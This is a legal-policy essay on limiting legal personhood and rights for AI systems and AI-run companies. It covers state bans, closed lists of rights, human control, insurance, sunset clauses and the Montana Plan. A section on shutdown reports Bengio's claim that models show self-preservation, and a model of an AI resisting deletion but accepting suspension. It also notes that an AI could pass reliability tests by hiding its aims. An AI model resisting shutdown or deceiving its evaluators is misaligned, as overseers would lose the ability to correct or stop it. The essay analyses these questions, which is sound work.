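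If the shop were in Ohio and HB 469 had passed, its lawyer would have a stronger argument. The bill would void the appointment of an AI manager in "any" corporation or other legal entity. If that included companies from other states, the shop could argue that nobody with authority had signed the contract. The AIC might use the same argument to escape its own promises. An Ohio judge would have to choose between Ohio's declared policy and the usual practice of applying Delaware law. The AIC could avoid the problem by appointing a human manager who always followed the AI agent's advice.

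### The federal challenge to state AI laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration must persuade judges that a law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it.

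A simple ban like Idaho's would be hard for the task force to challenge. The order directs it to challenge state laws on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or contradict federal law. Idaho's ban requires nothing of developers, and no federal statute makes an AI system a legal person. Ohio's bill would be easier to challenge because it would impose safety duties, accident reports and liability on companies that sell the same software across the country.

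Congress does not appear to have passed its own ban on AI personhood. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill that Scott recommended to Ohio's legislators, would require AI systems to tell users regularly that they are not human, but it would not decide the systems' legal status. If Congress overrode state regulation of AI development, Idaho's ban might survive as a rule about who can sue in Idaho's courts.

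### How easily a state could repeal its ban

A later legislature could repeal any of these laws with an ordinary statute, contrary to The Regulatory Review's objection that they close the question of AI personhood permanently. When Utah defended its ban in court, the Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) stated that nothing in the ban prevented later legislatures from "readily amending or repealing" it. The ban forbids the legislature itself to grant personhood, but a newer statute normally prevails over an older one. Legislators could also keep the ban and pass a separate law exempting certain AI systems.

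Repeal would be harder politically. Idaho's ban passed by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate, and Utah's by 58 to 11 and 19 to 6. Legislators seeking repeal would also have to publicly defend rights for AI, which few voters currently support.

A law that denies legal personhood to AI restrains judges more than legislators. It stops a state court from extending a judge-made remedy to an AI system, but the legislature could usually have reversed such a ruling afterwards. It cannot stop a court from recognising a constitutional right, which would be the hardest kind of right to undo.

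## Limits on what AI systems and companies may be granted

Lawmakers have options between banning AI personhood and granting it in full. They can give AI systems a few rights with conditions attached, or restrict what companies may do, so that an AI system gains less by running a company.

### A closed list of rights

A closed list is meant to keep one protection from leading to more. The statute would name the rights that a registered AI system has and state that it has no others. For the bargains that Salib and Goldstein propose, the list could be limited to the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue over breaches and injuries. If lawyers then asked a judge to add a right to refuse retraining, the judge could answer that the legislature had left it out on purpose.

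In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a similar idea, "patchy rights", for systems whose moral status reasonable people dispute. Such a system would have full rights in some areas of life and none in others. It might have full protection against robbery but no right to privacy, and officials could pause it in many more circumstances than they could detain a human adult, as long as they followed a formal process. Schwitzgebel thinks this would work better than scaling every right to the probability that the system is a person. If damages were scaled that way, someone who cheated a "15 percent person" out of $1,000 would pay back only $150 and keep $850.

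Companies were also once limited to a closed list of activities. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce a contract to build a railway in Belgium. The company's founding document allowed it to make railway carriages but not to build railways, so the contractor, Riche, lost his claim. Lawyers responded by drafting founding documents that listed every business they could think of. A British company formed today can do anything lawful unless its own rules restrict it.

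Businesses and legislatures did more than judges to get rid of those lists, because the lists were a nuisance to everyone who dealt with companies. A list for AI systems would face the same pressure, some of it from people like Riche who only want to know that their contracts are binding.

### Human control

Hoel and Aguirre want to stop AI systems from using company rights without a human in charge. They recommend natural-person control, meaning that identified humans direct each AI system and are accountable for it. They would also require AI systems to be registered and to make decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody can use a system to avoid liability. Companies could still use AI. Hoel would reserve rights for conscious human beings and the organisations they make up, which can include AI systems.

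In June 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and operate, with human shareholders permitted but not required, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). He had already sent a draft bill to Argentina's Congress. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that there would be nobody to hold accountable, since prison is no punishment for a machine. Milei replied that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them.

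Authorities can already do all of that to an ordinary company and can also prosecute its managers. Milei's reply is a fair argument for making AI systems act through companies, but it doesn't justify removing the humans.

Human control can easily become a formality. A manager who had to approve 4,000 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour day would have about seven seconds for each, and would presumably approve nearly all of them. A better rule would require her approval only for important decisions, such as large loans or political donations, and make her personally liable if she approved one without reviewing it.

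Making an AI system's decisions readable is also difficult, because a language model can write a clear explanation that does not describe how it reached its decision. A court would also need the model's instructions, the data it received and an independent log of its actions. Registration is simpler, as long as it works like car registration, which records an owner without making the car a legal person.

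Hoel and Aguirre's most unusual recommendation is for "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers used only these, refusing rights to AI systems would wrong nobody. But scientists would first have to agree on which designs cannot be conscious. The recommendation would also do little to reduce public sympathy for AI systems, which depends on how a system behaves. Eliza's users, for example, felt understood by a program that almost nobody would call conscious.

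### A company inside a company

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, expects that as AI systems grow more autonomous, the law will still name a responsible human, but that person will no longer decide anything important. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI system act through an operating company with a defined purpose. A holding company under human control would own the operating company and bear ultimate liability for it. The operating company could own property, make contracts and be sued. The humans could reverse the arrangement. Brensing takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

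His design counters the premise that grants of rights are hard to undo, because a company can be closed without a ruling on what an AI system deserves. Europe is a sensible place to try it, because business companies there have fewer constitutional rights that an AI system could use. National company law may still be an obstacle. In Germany, for example, the managing director of a limited company must be human.

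The humans who could reverse the arrangement would also profit from it, so they might wait too long to do so. Their holding company would have limited liability too, so its "ultimate" responsibility would extend only as far as its assets. An AI system would have little reason to trust partners who could close its company at any time, although Brensing describes the scheme as cooperation rather than control. Giving a regulator its own power to close the operating company would reduce the risk of delay but give the AI system even less reason to trust the arrangement.

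### Capital and insurance

If an AI-run company causes more harm than it can pay for, its owner benefits at the victims' expense. Requiring such companies to hold capital and insurance would remove much of that benefit, which would weaken the premise that protections for AI systems strengthen the companies that own them. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, argue that AI agents with legal personhood would need assets in their own name that a court could seize.

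Insuring against rare disasters is much cheaper than holding capital in reserve. If a fire like the $5 million one caused by the heating company's AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, and an insurer that added 30 percent for costs and profit would charge $6,500. If the company instead had to keep $5 million in reserve, and could have earned 6 percent more by investing it in the business, the reserve would cost it $300,000 a year. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the system and to refuse cover if nobody kept independent logs.

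But insurers set prices from past accidents, and new AI systems have had few. Many companies may also use the same model. If 10,000 heating companies did, and one faulty update caused a fire at each, the insurers would owe $50 billion at once. Policies also tend to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and a court might treat an AI agent's break-in at a hospital network as deliberate.

The amounts can also go out of date. Since 1985, American firms that carry ordinary freight between states by lorry have needed at least $750,000 of insurance cover. The minimum had not changed by 2025, although inflation had removed about two thirds of its value.

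### Expiry dates

Delaware's draft has a sunset clause, under which the law would expire unless legislators renewed it. Such a clause weakens the premise that grants are hard to undo, because supporters must win a vote to keep them. In Volokh's example, a proposal to abolish school vouchers gets 50 percent of the vote and fails, because any change needs 55 percent. If the vouchers expired after five years, their supporters would need 55 percent to renew them and would also get only 50, so the vouchers would end. But a proposal for secular vouchers would still get 60 percent, so the slide could begin again.

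Legislators often renew laws that have expiry dates. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons, however, expired on schedule in 2004. AI-run companies could have employees, customers and lobbyists by the time a temporary law on such companies came up for renewal, which is a reason to keep its first term short.

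A short term also has drawbacks. Few landlords would sign a 20-year lease with an entity that might cease to exist in three years. A short term would also undermine the safety argument for AI rights, because peace in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. With their numbers, an AI system that knew its rights would end after 500 exchanges could expect a payoff of only 1,500 from trade, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack.

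### Whether AI rights would forbid switching a system off

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to AI rights for safety reasons. The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* quotes him as saying that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compares granting such rights to giving citizenship to extraterrestrials known to be hostile.

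Not every legal right would prevent the shutdown of an AI system. A right to own a bank account does not include a right to keep running, and a state can dissolve a company that an AI system manages. But the courts would protect a right to continued existence, which might well prevent a shutdown.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon assume that American law has recognised some future AI system as a natural person with a right to "continuity of existence", and ask whether the government could still switch it off. They conclude that it could, as long as somebody could switch it on again.

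#### Suspension and deletion

Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between an off-switch, which suspends the system and saves its weights and current state, and a kill-switch, which destroys it. A human prisoner ages and lives through every day of her sentence, but a suspended system would experience nothing and could later resume where it stopped. They conclude that suspension would restrict the system's liberty without ending its existence. Governments already restrict people's liberty to protect the public, through quarantine, pretrial detention and compulsory psychiatric care.

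The US Constitution requires due process, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on how much process is enough. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court decided that a hearing afterwards was sufficient. It weighed how much the decision mattered to him, the risk of mistakes that more procedure would prevent, and the burden that procedure would put on the government and the public.

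Suppose a monitoring program flags an AI person as planning to attack a power grid. A week's suspension would do the AI person little harm. The warning could easily be wrong, but officials could correct the mistake by switching the system back on. The public could lose a great deal if officials waited. These considerations favour suspending the system at once and holding the hearing later.

Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system that was not itself a person could watch for signs of danger and quickly suspend AI persons. AI persons would promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. Each AI person would also name a human or AI agent in advance to represent it while it was suspended. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore it. A longer suspension would need regular reviews, at which the government might have to show that no available retraining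 method would make the system safe. They acknowledge that without such reviews, a suspension could become permanent and amount to deletion.

They expect the most controversy over suspending a system for what it might do. American law sometimes allows people to be confined for what they might do, but it requires strong evidence. Since 1979, for instance, a state has needed "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely.

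Deletion would be much harder to justify than suspension. Courts that weigh one right against another usually ask whether a milder measure would be enough. If suspension would remove the danger, deletion would fail that test. Alexander and Simon compare deletion to the death penalty. They would allow it, if at all, only after a criminal trial and only where the law permitted so severe a punishment.

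#### Whether a system would accept suspension

Alexander and Simon argue that a guarantee against deletion could make AI systems easier to switch off. Suppose a system values running freely at 100, being suspended with a promise of fair review at 60, and being deleted at 0. If it resists, it has a 40 percent chance of staying free and is otherwise deleted, so resistance is worth 40 to it. It would therefore resist deletion but accept suspension. The numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the system believes the promise.

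#### What remains of Bengio's objection

Alexander and Simon have answered the claim that rights would make every shutdown illegal, but their reply is weaker on what happens to a dangerous system after it is shut down. Somebody could steal the saved weights, or a careless official could restart the system, whereas a deleted system cannot come back if no other copies exist. They accept that some risk would remain. For a model that could design a biological weapon, even a small risk might be too much, and the law they describe would make that risk hard to remove.

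They would also limit natural personhood to systems that reliably act morally and keep their promises, so a system that nobody could make safe would probably have no rights that prevent people from shutting it down. This limit helps only if the tests of a system's reliability are accurate. In Bengio's comparison, people already know that the aliens are hostile, but an AI system could pass a test by hiding its aims.

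The article also does not explain what would happen to ordinary commercial shutdowns. Its procedures are for governments protecting the public from danger, but developers now retire models whenever they like, often because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. If a model were a natural person, its developer could hardly suspend it to save electricity. Legislators would have to decide whether developers kept the power to shut models down, and who would pay to run a model that nobody wanted to use.

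Storage is a smaller problem. Alexander and Simon point out that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which suggests that storage is affordable. But that promise covers only the weights, and their definition of suspension also requires saving the system's current state.

### The power to change a company's charter

For companies, the oldest safeguard is the power to change or repeal corporate charters, which states reserved after *Dartmouth College*. New York's constitution provides that the laws under which companies form "may be altered from time to time or repealed". Delaware's company statute can be amended or repealed "at the pleasure of the General Assembly". Most other states have similar clauses, and these powers are still in force, which weakens the premise that grants are hard to undo.

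In 1872, the Massachusetts legislature used its reserved power to repeal the charter of a freight railway in Boston, and it let a new company take over the tracks in return for compensation. A shareholder sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881). But the Court added that a repeal does not destroy property a company has already acquired, and that its shareholders and creditors can still claim that property.

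If a legislature repealed the charter of an AI-run company with no shareholders, nobody could claim the money left after the creditors were paid, so the statute would have to name a recipient in advance.

More importantly, although the reserved power overcomes the objection that a charter is a contract the state may not break, it does not let a state violate the rest of the Constitution. For example, a legislature could not amend a newspaper company's charter to forbid criticism of the governor.

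### An amendment for natural persons only

A constitutional amendment could avoid that limit. The We the People Amendment, which Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington State has introduced in several Congresses, would make constitutional rights "the rights of natural persons only". Legislatures would decide what privileges companies had, and governments would have to regulate or prohibit election spending. The amendment contradicts the premise that companies' rights do not depend on human traits. An AI system that ran a company could still use the company's private-law rights, but the company would have no constitutional rights.

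The proposal does not appear to have reached a vote in either house. If the present Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. After passing Congress, it would still need the approval of 38 states.

The amendment could also harm people who act through companies for good reasons. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group incorporated in New York, at a time when members who were identified could lose their jobs or be in danger. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the group assert its members' rights on their behalf. Under the amendment, a court might require the members to sue for themselves, which would reveal their names.

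The amendment might not exclude AI systems either. Alexander and Simon think its central phrase, "natural persons", could one day include some of them. A court that agreed could give those systems every constitutional right that companies had lost. Human listeners would also keep their rights, so users could still argue that a state may not stop them from reading a chatbot's answers, even if the company could no longer make that argument for them.

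### The Montana plan

Montana has tried to limit companies' political power without amending the US Constitution. On 3 November 2026, about 65 percent of voters approved Initiative 194, known as the Montana Plan. It bars "artificial persons" from contributing "anything of value" to candidates, political parties or state ballot issues (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). In Montana, this would stop an AI system from turning a company's wealth into political influence, which would weaken the premise that legal protection gives its holder the means to win more protection.

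Montana banned companies from spending on elections in 1912, after decades of domination by wealthy mine owners, the Copper Kings. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*. The new law, I-194, instead changes the powers the state grants to companies so that they no longer include spending money to influence elections, according to KTVQ's *Montana passes I-194 to limit corporate spending on elections*. Supporters rely on Marshall's view in *Dartmouth College* that a company has only the properties its charter gives it.

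A company that breaks the rule can lose privileges such as limited liability until it gives up the money and complies with the law. According to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, the law also covers companies registered elsewhere, but exempts individuals, political committees and genuine news and commentary. Elon Musk could therefore still spend his own money on Montana elections, but Tesla could not. Similarly, the human owner of an AI-run company could take its profits as dividends and donate them, even on the AI system's advice.

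The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but opponents sued within 48 hours of the vote. The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and the state Republican Party (Thomas, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*). They argue that the law violates the First Amendment and is too vague and too broad. They fear, for example, that a group could face penalties for publishing scorecards of legislators' votes.

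Ambarian (2026) reported on 16 November, in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*, that the state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, would not defend the law. The campaign behind the law may ask to defend it in his place, but the campaign could then be unable to appeal. When California's officials refused to defend a ballot initiative against same-sex marriage, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that its sponsors had no standing to appeal without them.

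Montana's Republican legislature could also amend or repeal the law. If it does, supporters plan another vote in 2028. Hawaii passed a similar law in May 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce is challenging Hawaii's law in court, and the American Civil Liberties Union has told the court that the law violates the First Amendment.

### Conditions that a state may not impose

The main legal obstacle to the Montana plan is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which says that a government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could have refused them the benefit. Companies have relied on this doctrine for more than a century. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not revoke a Missouri builder's licence to do business for using the federal courts.

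Governments can still decide what their money is used for. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let the federal government bar the family-planning projects it funded from giving advice about abortion, partly because clinics could give that advice in separate projects with other funds. In 2013 it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule also controlled what the groups said outside the programme.

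Montana could therefore give a company a grant to clean up a river and forbid it to spend the grant on elections. Initiative 194 is more like the AIDS rule, because it covers all the company's money and threatens its limited liability. Hansen's *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations’ political spending* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer, Owen Yeates, as saying that Montana "cannot require people to surrender their First Amendment rights" just because they have joined together to speak.

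Supporters reply that Montana is defining what a company is, not granting benefits in exchange for its silence. The Supreme Court has largely rejected that argument. In *Citizens United*, the majority accepted that states give companies special advantages, including limited liability, but held that a state cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return. It also held that a separate political committee is not an adequate substitute for the company's own speech. Lower courts must follow that decision, so the Montana plan will probably fail unless the Supreme Court changes its position.

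### AI persons "without constitutional rights"

A state legislature could do little to avoid all this by simply declaring that AI persons have no constitutional rights, because a state cannot decide who holds rights under the US Constitution. For example, a statute might let registered AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, but define them as legal persons "without constitutional rights". That clause would be redundant unless a court found that AI systems do have such rights, and then it could not overrule the court.

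The legislature could instead make every AI system waive its constitutional rights when it registers. Whether that would be an unconstitutional condition depends on whether the system has any rights to waive. When the AIDS funding rule returned to the Supreme Court in 2020, the justices upheld it for the American groups' foreign affiliates because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Under current law, an AI system would probably be in the same position, so its waiver would be valid. But if a court later held that AI persons had freedom of speech, the state could not make them give it up in return for a bank account, and the waiver of that right would fail.

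Property raises a similar problem. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that once a state grants a property right, the Constitution determines what procedure is fair for taking it away. A school board had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, without letting him respond to the charge that he had hidden a criminal conviction. Ohio law gave him a property right in his job by allowing dismissal only for cause, but the dismissal procedure it set did not include a hearing beforehand.

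The Due Process Clause would protect an AI system's property only if the system counted as a "person" under the Clause, and a state statute calling it a person would not settle that. If it did count, the state could still decide what the system may own, but the Constitution would set the minimum procedure for confiscating that property.

The clause would also leave human listeners' rights in place. Even if AI persons had no right to speak, a voter who wanted to read their opinions could challenge a law suppressing those opinions, as the addressee did in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*.

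A legislature would do better to grant AI systems less than to grant them ownership and disclaim constitutional protection. It could let a registered AI system spend from an account that closes on a fixed date, with any remaining balance going to a named charity. Closing the account would then take nothing that the system had a right to keep. The statute could also avoid the word "person". Ehrett notes that law develops by analogy and that the rights of companies already provide one possible basis for AI personhood, so calling AI systems persons would make the comparison with companies easier.

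The legislature could go further and provide that the scheme ends if a court finds that registered AI systems have constitutional rights. Lawyers who claimed free speech for an AI system would then risk its bank account, and a judge might strike the provision down as a penalty for asserting a right. Even if the provision worked, it would end only the rights granted by the statute, and the court's ruling would still stand.
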